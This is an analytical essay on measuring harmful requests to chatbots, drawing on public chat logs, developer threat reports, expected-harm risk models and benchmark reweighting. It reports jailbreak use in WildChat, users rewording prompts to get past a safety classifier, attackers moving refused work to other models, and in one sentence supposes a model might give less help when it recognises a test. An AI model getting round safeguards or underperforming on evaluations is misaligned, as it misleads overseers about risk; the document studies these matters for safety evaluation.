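For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered the public free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations. Users didn't need an account. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, a rough count of users. OpenAI's moderation tool, which screens text for sexual content, violence, harassment, hate and self-harm, flagged 6.05% of the users' messages.

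*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations with 25 models, collected from a website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side. The same moderation tool flagged at least one message, from the user or the model, in 54,427 of the conversations.

| Category | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M (conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 5.93% | 3.40% |
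| Violence | 0.79% | 0.95% |
| Harassment | 0.70% | 2.12% |
| Hate | 0.14% | 0.36% |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 0.09% |

Yu and colleagues used four of the WildChat figures as prevalences in their reweighted scores, leaving out harassment. They relabelled violence as "violence/extremism", although the original category is violence alone. Their numbers match those in the WildChat paper, but that paper has two slightly different figures for sexual content. The figure in its breakdown is 5.93%, with no unit specified. In its text, sexual messages are 88.51% of flagged user messages, or 5.4% of all user messages. The discrepancy hardly matters because sexual content is about a hundred times as common as self-harm.

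A larger problem is that a flagged message may not be a harmful request. Someone writing a crime novel can trigger the violence label, and 61.9% of a sample of English WildChat conversations were about creative writing or help with writing. The tool may also miss harmful requests, such as a politely worded question about making a toxin. None of the five categories covers fraud, hacking or weapons, so these tables give no prevalence for the requests that most concern a worst-case evaluator.

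Zhao and colleagues also searched WildChat for seven well-known jailbreaks that users had copied from the internet, and found 9,845 occurrences. WildChat contains 2,639,415 exchanges, each a user's message and a reply, so if each occurrence is one message, these jailbreaks appear in 0.37% of queries. Yu and colleagues put the share at about 1% of queries because they divided by the number of conversations, 1,039,785. At most 1,297 IP addresses, or 0.6% of the total, used any of the seven. These figures leave out jailbreaks that users wrote themselves, so the full number of jailbreaks is higher. Three prompts with names like Narotica and EroticaChan account for two thirds of the occurrences, which suggests that the typical jailbreak in WildChat was an attempt to get pornography.

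### How much effort the harm would take

Category shares don't show how hard the harm would be to carry out. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026), which proposes weighting severity by feasibility, compares real prompts with benchmark prompts by how hard the harm would be to carry out. Chen, Tam and colleagues used a set of moderation models to find unsafe prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M and in WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger version of WildChat. OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b then rated how much effort a bad actor would need.

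| Level | What the harm requires | Examples in the rating instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic internet skills at most | Writing a threatening message, copying a phishing template |
| 2 | Some technical knowledge | Setting up a phishing website |
| 3 | Solid technical expertise | Writing custom malware, making methamphetamine |
| 4 | Advanced skills and significant resources | Making a nerve agent |
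| 5 | World-class expertise and extensive resources | Developing a biological weapon |

The unsafe prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M averaged 1.35 and those in WildChat 1.13. The four benchmarks averaged higher, with 1.5 for SORRY-Bench, 1.6 for StrongREJECT, and 2.1 for both AdvBench and HarmBench. Chen and colleagues conclude that benchmarks contain too many difficult attacks that ordinary users rarely ask about, so a developer who optimises for benchmarks may neglect the common, easy attacks.

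The size of the mismatch depends on the benchmark. SORRY-Bench is closer to LMSYS-Chat-1M than the two real logs are to each other. On 115 prompts that people had also rated, the rating model chose the same level 68% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, with an average error of 0.36 levels. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts, but a consistent tendency to rate one kind of prompt too high would not. Such a tendency could explain the gap of 0.15 levels between LMSYS-Chat-1M and SORRY-Bench, but is unlikely to explain the gap of almost a whole level between WildChat and HarmBench.

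The averages for real prompts may be too low because moderation models selected which prompts were rated. If these models detect obscenity more reliably than technical questions with a harmful purpose, the sample will contain too many level 1 prompts.

An average also hides rare cases. If every prompt is rated from 1 to 5, a mean of 1.13 could come from 87% of prompts at level 1 and 13% at level 2, or from about 97% at level 1 and 3% at level 5. Chen and colleagues report that real prompts cluster at the low end, but even a tiny share at level 5 would matter to someone worried about biological weapons.

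Low effort doesn't make a harm mild, either. A threatening message takes no skill and can terrify the person who receives it.

### What developers have published

Developers have larger and more recent logs, but they publish few prevalence figures for harmful requests. The most detailed recent ones concern users in distress. These users may not be asking for anything harmful, but a bad answer could hurt them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of warning sign:

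| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These small percentages represent many people because ChatGPT has so many users. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives a lower figure of 700 million users, which works out to 1.05 million people a week. A model that mishandled 1% of these people's conversations would fail more than 10,000 people every week.

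The rates also depend on whether one counts users or messages, as the two columns show. The share of users is three times the share of messages for suicidal intent and seven times for psychosis or mania, because one message is enough to include a user, while that user's other messages lower the message share. If the users counted for suicidal intent wrote as much as everyone else, the figures would imply that a third of their messages contained warning signs. They probably wrote more, which would make the fraction smaller. The user figure also covers only explicit signs, while the message figure includes implicit ones.

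OpenAI's message figure for suicidal intent and WildChat's figure for self-harm are both 0.05%, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the categories, classifiers and users all differ.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked for emotional conversations in a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans. According to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), 2.9% were "affective", a category that includes counselling, coaching and companionship. Companionship and roleplay together made up 0.5%, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* describes another Anthropic study with a broader definition, in which about 6% of a million conversations sought personal advice, including advice about careers and money.

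### Rare categories and imperfect classifiers

All of these figures depend on automated classifiers, because there are too many conversations for people to read. For rare categories, as with rare failures, false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose that 0.05% of messages show suicidal intent, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. In a million messages, it would find 475 of the 500 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Counting the flags would give a prevalence of 0.15%, three times the true rate. For a category that makes up 6% of messages, the same classifier would give 5.8%.

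If the error rates are known, the estimate can be corrected:

true prevalence = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

Here d is the share of real cases the classifier catches and f is the share of other messages it wrongly flags. In the example, the correction recovers the true 0.05%. But if the analyst believes f is 0.12% when it is 0.10%, the corrected figure falls to 0.03%. OpenAI gives a similar warning about rare conditions and calls its numbers current best estimates that may change materially.

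In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched LMSYS-Chat-1M for messages that insulted, threatened or tried to coerce the model. A list of word patterns and the moderation tool's harassment and hate labels together flagged 3.0% of 1.5 million user messages. After an AI judge checked samples of the flagged messages, the estimate fell to 0.90%. Many of the messages that only the moderation tool flagged were requests for racist jokes and similar material. They weren't hostile to the model, but a safety evaluator would still count them as harmful requests, so the size of this correction depends on which kind of message is being counted.

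Classifiers also miss cases. Zeng and colleagues checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found that four should have been flagged. If that rate held for all unflagged messages, the missed cases would outnumber the detected ones, though 29 messages are far too few to establish this. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues compared the moderation tool with a second classifier, Detoxify. Both tools flagged the same 3.73% of user messages, and at least one flagged 10.46%. Most of the disputed messages that the researchers checked by hand were toxic, so WildChat's usual figure of 6.05% is probably too low.

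Duplicates also inflate the counts. In Zeng and colleagues' audit, 37.4% of the flagged messages were exact copies of earlier ones. The word patterns for jailbreaks matched 6,403 messages but only 2,199 different texts. Repeated requests belong in a measure of traffic, since each one could produce a harmful response, but a tester measuring how varied harmful requests are should remove the duplicates.

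### Who is missing from the logs

The moderation tool's flag rate varies widely between collections of chats. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, it flagged 0.16% of user messages, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. The chatbots were similar, so most of the difference probably comes from who contributed and which conversations they were willing to make public.

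Selection effects probably left WildChat with too much erotica and too little of whatever people least want others to read. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration. Links on Reddit brought in particular communities, and the host, Hugging Face, is used mostly by people in IT. But everyone had to agree twice to the publication of their chats, which gave people planning a crime or in a mental health crisis a good reason to go elsewhere.

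WildChat's conversations are also two to three years out of date, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* About two thirds of those in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. When they used WildChat to forecast how often newer models would misbehave, their errors were much larger for problems involving agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks. People now have agents write and run code for them, and a log of short chats from 2023 contains hardly any such requests.

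The newer WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025 but has its own defects. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period and uses only data from before September 2024, to avoid most of the activity that wasn't real conversation. A prevalence calculated from the whole dataset could partly reflect messages from a few scripts. The dataset also identifies users only by a scrambled IP address. One person may have several addresses, and people in an office may share one, so user counts are approximate.

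Company statistics omit other groups. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a regularly updated page on how people use ChatGPT, covers individual accounts up to September 2026 but excludes enterprise customers and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI's *Data download*, which explains the method for an earlier edition, also excludes

- users who opted out of sharing their messages for training
- users who gave their age as under 18
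- deleted conversations
- accounts that were deactivated or banned

Excluding deleted chats and banned users removes much of the best evidence about harmful requests, because people who ask for something incriminating may delete the chat and OpenAI may ban them. These exclusions would make little difference to a study of recipes and homework. Temporary chats are probably missing too, since OpenAI doesn't train on them. Anthropic's sample came only from the Free and Pro plans, so it left out businesses and developers who use Claude through its API, the interface for other companies' software.

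### Refusals and bans change what people ask

Even a complete log would record only what people ask of a particular model under particular rules. Romantic or sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1% of Anthropic's sample, while nearly 6% of WildChat was sexual. The two categories differ, and the services attracted different people, but Claude's rules may also contribute to the gap. Axios notes that Claude's training actively discourages such roleplay, and users who expect a refusal have little reason to ask. Still, *What LLM Users Want*, an article about an earlier Anthropic study, reports that many users wrote prompts to get sexually explicit roleplay past Claude's safety classifier.

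In LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose conversations all come from one website, users sent flagged messages in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, an open model without safety training, but in only 3% of those with Llama-2-13B-chat, which usually refused. This fits the idea that refusals drive people away. However, the share was also only 3% for the smaller Vicuna-13B, which lacked safety training too. Vicuna-13B was the website's default model, so many of its users had not chosen it, whereas people who wanted explicit stories may have sought out the larger version. Zheng and colleagues did not remove duplicates from these counts, so a few persistent users or scripts may also have contributed to the differences.

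Zeng and colleagues found better evidence that people choose a model for what it will allow. They looked at the first message of each conversation, which the user writes before the model has replied. The share of these messages flagged for harassment or hate ranged from 0.20% for one model to 7.03% for another. Removing duplicate openings reduced this 36-fold range to about 15-fold, still much wider than the range for later messages. Most of the difference must therefore come from the users, although the data don't show whether they chose a model for its reputation or for other reasons.

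Refusals also affect how long people keep trying. In WildChat, people who used the Narotica jailbreak sent it an average of 18 times per IP address, and it produced a flagged response 62% of the time. The older "Do Anything Now" prompt averaged four uses per IP address and succeeded 16% of the time. The two jailbreaks may have attracted different people, but their success rates probably also affected how often people came back.

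Suppose that 100 people want an explicit story and another 100 want instructions for a weapon. The model writes the stories, and each person in the first group sends 20 messages. It refuses the second group, whose members each try twice and leave. The log then contains 2,000 requests for explicit stories and 200 for weapon instructions. Prevalence weights based on this log would count explicit stories ten times as heavily as weapon instructions, although the same number of people wanted each.

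The bias can also go the other way, because some people respond to a refusal by rewording the request or getting angry, which adds flagged messages to the log. Zeng and colleagues found that the odds of a hostile or coercive message were about twice as high after a refusal as after other replies, though this is only a correlation. Counting people instead of messages would avoid both distortions and give the correct equal split in the example, but it would still miss everyone who expected a refusal and never asked.

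## Capable attackers and services that nobody monitors

The argument for worst-case weighting depends on the assumption that the most dangerous users are few and skilled, and that some of them never appear in a developer's logs. Researchers can't test this with chat logs. The best public evidence comes from AI companies' threat reports, which describe misuse the companies have found and stopped. These reports confirm that some capable attackers run models that nobody monitors. They also describe many attackers who used ordinary commercial services, some of whom had modest skills.

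### Who turned up on monitored services

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Almost all of them used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only one that involved its strongest classes of model, Fable and Mythos, was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Some of the larger cases were:

| Who | Target | Reported outcome |
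|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Stolen mailboxes from makers of drone parts; over 300,000 identity records from a North African government body |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Software companies, an airline and others | Over a terabyte of data from one company; data on about 200 client organisations from another |
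| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Personal data on students and on citizens of a Southeast Asian country |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, including political parties and media | Access to at least 14; about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Guided rockets and missiles | A test firing that apparently failed |
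| Chinese app studio | Dating-app users | AI personas that talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |

The espionage group is the most direct evidence against the idea that capable attackers avoid monitored services. Anthropic's findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. The group used Claude even though it could presumably have run a model on its own computers.

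Technical skill is also a weak guide to danger. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. It measures how worrying a case is, not how much damage followed. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. How the attackers used the model was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a network after a break-in averaged 56.4 out of 100, against 46.8 for the whole group. They made up 6.5% of the accounts, so the riskiest behaviour was rare even among known attackers.

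Influence operations mostly achieved little. Anthropic describes nine, and the ones that reached a wide audience did so through state radio and television. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, whose posts drew little or no visible response. Fraud may have done more damage. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian romance scam that appears to have targeted hundreds of people at a time and taken thousands of dollars a day, though those figures come from the scammers' own messages.

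Google (2025) also named state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China that had tried to use AI in their operations. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the benefit to attackers as higher productivity, but by May the company was describing use on an industrial scale. Google has also identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have discovered it in time to prevent that.

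Anthropic's five biological cases are the hardest to classify. They involve working scientists who studied subjects such as bird flu and toxins and hid their location or the nature of their research. The same work could help make a vaccine or a weapon, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm. A tester who wants to put all the weight on the most severe category would first have to decide whether requests like theirs belong in it.

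### Why the cases don't give a rate

Dividing the number of published cases by the number of users does not give the prevalence of misuse. Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) quotes an OpenAI report that covered ten cases when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, but ten is only the number of cases that OpenAI wrote up. Anthropic warns that its own cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail about those 832.

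Nobody knows how many attackers the companies miss. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. A company that finds 1,000 attackers through these sources could have found 80% of a total of 1,250, or 8% of a total of 12,500.

In principle, the overlap between two sources could be used to estimate the total number of attackers. If automated tools find 400 attackers and partners report 100, of whom the tools had already found 50, the tools seem to catch about half, which suggests a total of 800. This works only if the two sources are independent. Someone who hides well will probably escape both, so the real total would be higher, and the attackers missing from the estimate would include some of the most capable.

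Trends have the same problem. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They think attackers are doing riskier things, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at finding higher-risk attackers, relative to lower-risk ones, the share would have risen this much without any change in the attackers.

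It is also unclear what unit to count. One Iranian operator used free accounts across 16 organisations. A platform for biologists put dozens of researchers behind one connection. The French-speaking activist used stolen credentials, so the activity appeared under other customers' names.

Many of these operations also contained few requests that a tester would recognise as harmful. The instructions for the dating personas looked like ordinary roleplay, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian operator, but the safeguards were less consistent when no single request made the purpose clear. A 90% refusal rate on obvious requests would therefore overstate how much of the operation Claude blocked.

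### What a refusal prevents when there is a substitute

In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without it. A safety evaluation would count the refusal as a success, yet it seems to have prevented very little. (The campaign itself also achieved very little. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art website Pixiv had 108 views.)

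According to the user's reports, the wider programme ran Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own computers. But a substitute doesn't always need to be open-weight. The platform for biologists used another company's more permissive model for prompts that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that attackers increasingly use several models, so a refusal may only move one part of the work to another model.

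Attackers don't always take the unmonitored option. The two influence operations that OpenAI reported in June 2026 used ChatGPT, although the Chinese programme favoured locally run models. OpenAI says it can't tell why the operators used ChatGPT. Convenience or quality may have mattered more to them than the chance of being caught.

The harm that a model adds to what people could do without it is its marginal risk. For a single attempt, the expected harm that a refusal prevents is

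(P₁ − P₀) × h

where P₁ is the attacker's chance of success with the model's help, P₀ is the chance with the best substitute, and h is the harm that a success would cause. If the substitute is just as good, the refusal prevents nothing.

The harm a model prevents by refusing to help an attacker depends on which other models the attacker can use, and tests of hacking ability give a rough idea of how much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed none of its ten attempts. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two out of ten and Anthropic's Mythos Preview six out of ten. If these were an attacker's real chances and a successful attack cost the victim $4 million, a refusal by Mythos Preview would prevent $2.4 million of expected harm if the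 best substitute were like Opus 4.6, and $1.6 million if it were like GPT-5.5. These figures are rough because ten attempts per model are too few for precise rates and a simulated network is easier to study than a defended one.

In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. How much this gap matters depends on the task. In the simulated attack, one model never succeeded, while a model two months newer succeeded more often than not. For writing social media posts, a year-old model is good enough. Refusals therefore protect most against new abilities, and the protection fades as substitutes improve.

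In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude, but safeguards on the stronger models confined the work to two of the weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these two gave mainly clerical help, and much less than a more capable model could have given.

Training on a closed model's answers can also help its substitutes catch up. Anthropic reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba, which develops Qwen, collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 as training data. Anthropic's research suggests that a model trained on such exchanges can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if few of the exchanges concern biology or hacking. A safety evaluation that graded each answer separately would rate nearly all the answers as harmless.

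*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) applies marginal reasoning to OpenAI's own open-weight models, gpt-oss. Because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of dangerous capability. It may have slightly increased the biological capability available from open-weight models. These results were one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing gpt-oss. The test is worst-case-weighted in a way that a refusal rate can't be, because it measures what the model can do after an attacker has removed its refusals. However, it compares gpt-oss with the alternatives available in August 2025, and a released model stays available permanently.

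An evaluator could add marginal risk to the weights by multiplying each category's prevalence and severity by the gap between the tested model and its best substitute. This would reduce the weight of propaganda and increase the weight of newly possible kinds of hacking. But if two companies have equally capable models, each model is a substitute for the other, so each company can argue that its own refusals prevent nothing, even though refusals by both would prevent a great deal. Anterola and colleagues favour common minimum thresholds partly to stop companies from matching the weakest safeguards in this way.

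### Estimating harm without a frequency

When nobody can observe how often something happens, a risk model uses an estimate instead. Anterola and colleagues base their risk model on expected harm, the measure that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Koessler and colleagues would use such estimates to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous without extra safeguards, and then test models for those capabilities. They don't think the estimates are reliable enough to decide directly whether a company should release a model.

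For each kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm per success. The harm due to AI is the difference between the total with AI and the total without it. A release factor s then scales this for the way in which people can get the model. Public access through an API has a factor of 1.

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to ten kinds of cyberattack by people using a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Four of the ten show how it works:

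| Attack | Extra attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware and takeover of company networks | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |

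All ten add up to $67.9 billion a year. About 73% of this comes from common, low-skill crime, and only $0.25 billion comes from the most sophisticated attackers. So a model designed to set thresholds for severe risks produces a total that mostly reflects frequent, moderate ones. This is partly due to the inputs, which are the authors' own guesses. For example, the authors assume that most newcomers to sophisticated hacking will fail. But even if AI-assisted newcomers succeeded as often as today's experts, the most sophisticated attacks would contribute only about $3.6 billion. The costliest event in the model causes $10 billion of damage, so anything worse has no weight in the total.

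The total counts only extra attempts, not higher success rates among existing attackers. If the 80 million phishing attempts assumed to happen anyway also succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, that would add $16 billion. The total also leaves out AI's help to defenders. Cutting the harm from low-skill crime by 75% to allow for that help would lower the total to about $30.7 billion.

The release factor makes a much bigger difference:

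| How people get the model | Release factor | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's staff only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues break the factor down as

s = A × C × T × D + L

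Here A is the share of attackers who get access, C is how much of the model's capability they can still use, T is how much work they can put through it, D is the chance that monitoring misses them, and L allows for leaks such as theft of the model. Refusals lower C, so a measured unsafe-response rate could enter the calculation there.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the factors are, for now, guesses without a source. Under these factors, safety filters reduce total harm by about 42% and hinder national intelligence services more than they hinder common phishers, which is odd if skilled attackers are better at getting around refusals. The model also compares AI with no AI, so it estimates gross harm, not marginal risk. Withholding an AI model that has an equally good open-weight substitute would prevent much less harm than the table suggests.

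Still, they consider the method workable for cyber risk because people can check parts of it against records. A survey of earlier estimates puts the damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $16.6 billion of losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 gives a lower bound. Researchers can also measure progress in simulated networks. At the low end of the interval, the figure for a public API would fall to $13.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues therefore make a firm claim only about public access, for which they say the figure exceeds a benchmark of $1 billion a year across the whole interval. That conclusion holds even if the damage estimate is far off, but it also depends on AI adding a substantial number of attacks. If AI increased each kind of attack by about a seventieth of what they assume, the central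 estimate would fall below $1 billion.

The benchmark comes from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to manage catastrophic risks. Anterola and colleagues give the threshold in both laws as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under the California law, the harm must come from a single incident.

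This standard weights the worst case much more heavily than an annual total does. The $19.2 billion from phishing consists of 1.92 million losses of $10,000 each. None of them comes close to the legal threshold, so an evaluation that followed the statute literally would give them zero weight. Anterola and colleagues recognise the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough order of magnitude.

### Why biological risk is harder to estimate

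For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues keep the formula but don't calculate a total. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in the modern era that N is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often such an attack succeeds from start to finish, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can supply estimates, but there is no record of real attacks to check them against.

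When a risk score multiplies its components, one component close to zero can bring the whole score close to zero, even if the others are high. Guru and colleagues avoided this by adding the components, so an attacker with working malware and no known victim still gets a substantial score. The drawback is that their score ranks which cases deserve attention and doesn't predict how much harm they will cause.

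Anterola and colleagues estimate P by dividing an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. An attacker has to get through all of them, so P is the product of the six probabilities, each conditional on success in the earlier stages. Today's language models help most with information. Later stages require physical materials and practical laboratory skill, which remain the main obstacles.

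Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through planning and a one in 10,000 chance of getting through everything else. The overall chance of success is one in 20,000. Perfect advice on planning would raise it to one in 10,000, which is still small but doubles the expected harm. The remaining obstacles may not reassure someone worried about a pandemic. Anterola and colleagues add that some stages have several possible routes, which makes success more likely than multiplying the probabilities suggests, and that automated laboratories and specialised biological software are weakening the physical barriers.

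The results are mixed. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52%, compared with 22% for experts. In a 2024 RAND experiment, however, adding a language model to internet access made no statistically significant difference to the quality of attack plans. In Anthropic's later trials, participants' written laboratory protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful. The trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall could both be noise. A model that recognised the trial as a test might also have given less help than it could.

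Anterola and colleagues identify one hacking test that covers a whole attack. Models haven't yet mastered it, and a government institute has used it on successive models. Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent in biology. They conclude that there is too little evidence to say when a model's biological risk calls for extra safeguards, and they describe what researchers would have to measure first.

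### Restricting who can use the strongest models

Developers already apply worst-case weighting when they limit access to a model because of what a few users might do with it. Anthropic doesn't offer its Mythos models to the general public. It gives defenders access to some hacking-related functions through a Cyber Verification Program. In a project called Glasswing, it studies the hacking abilities of its most capable model before wider release. OpenAI started a Trusted Access programme when it classified GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyber risk.

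Anterola and colleagues would make such measures automatic. They propose requiring developers to add safeguards once a model's success rate in the simulated network attack, with a fixed amount of computation, is distinguishable from zero. To prevent a single lucky success from triggering the requirement, they count a rate as distinguishable from zero only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero. But the lower end of the interval they chose is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so in practice any success would trigger the requirement.

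In biology, Anthropic argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities, because a classifier can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone with worse intentions. Restricting access mainly burdens legitimate users. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If most of the work was harmless even in this group, the harmless share among biologists in general must be very high. Under frequency weighting, a policy that turns them away produces many false refusals and prevents almost no observed harm.

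Access limits also make unsafe-response rates hard to compare. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts to use a public model, which responds unsafely to 1% of them. They get 100 unsafe responses. A second model responds unsafely to 50% of the same requests because its developer wants it to be useful to vetted specialists, but the vetting blocks 99.9% of the attempts. The attackers get only five unsafe responses from the second model, even though its unsafe-response rate in a test is 50 times higher.

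Vetting probably works least well against the attackers who matter most under worst-case weighting. An ordinary phisher will rarely pass an identity check, while an intelligence service can set up a convincing company or recruit an insider. Anterola and colleagues reflect this difference in their guesses, giving national attackers a release factor 90 times that of low-skill criminals. Testing these guesses would require data on how often impostors pass the checks and how often thieves take over approved accounts, much of which may not be public.

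Anthropic reports one determined attempt to get past its restrictions, by a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. An impostor who had passed the checks would have looked like any other approved customer.

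## What happens when benchmark results are reweighted

Anyone with some basis for the weights can reweight a published benchmark that reports results by category. Chat logs can show how common each category is, but severity ratings usually have to come from the benchmark itself, and most benchmarks don't include them.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks from machine-learning, language-processing and AI ethics conferences and from preprints. For 166 of them (79%), the main or only result was a pass-or-fail rate. Another 36 distinguished levels of severity. In 14 of these, the levels were justified by earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. In the other 22, they were based on the benchmark authors' judgment or a language model's labels, or no reason was given. In a pass-or-fail benchmark, a crude joke and a working bomb recipe each count as one failure, so anyone who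 wants to weight failures by severity has to assign the severities afterwards.

The reviewers stopped when they found no new patterns in further batches of benchmarks, and they treat their counts as indicative. But even if the true number of well-justified severity scales were twice their count, it would be only 13% of the total.

### Multiplying by prevalence

Yu and colleagues call their prevalence-weighted score for a category its calibrated frequency:

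calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The result estimates the share of all user messages that are harmful requests of that kind that the model doesn't refuse. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark whose categories are drawn from government regulations and company policies, and the prevalences come from the WildChat logs. The main example is Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024. Newer models have since replaced it, so the figures are only a historical illustration.

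| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 0.0115 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.0012 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 |

(These figures come from the paper's appendix. A table in its main text swaps the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence, so those two rows don't multiply out.)

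The refusal rates differ by at most 17 percentage points, but the calibrated frequencies differ by a factor of about a thousand. Sexual content makes up 90% of the 0.0128 total. If Haiku had answered every self-harm request, the total would have risen by about 0.0005, the same as if its refusal rate for sexual content had dropped by 0.8 points.

The multiplication assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts in the same category. This is doubtful here because a language model wrote most of the AIR 2024 prompts and people reviewed them, while the flagged WildChat messages include a lot of fiction. AIR 2024 also gives ambiguous responses half a point but counts only full refusals in the refusal rate, so the formula treats every ambiguous response as a failure. Yu and colleagues acknowledge WildChat's sampling bias and say they aren't trying to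 estimate risk precisely. A thousandfold difference would remain even if either input had fairly large errors.

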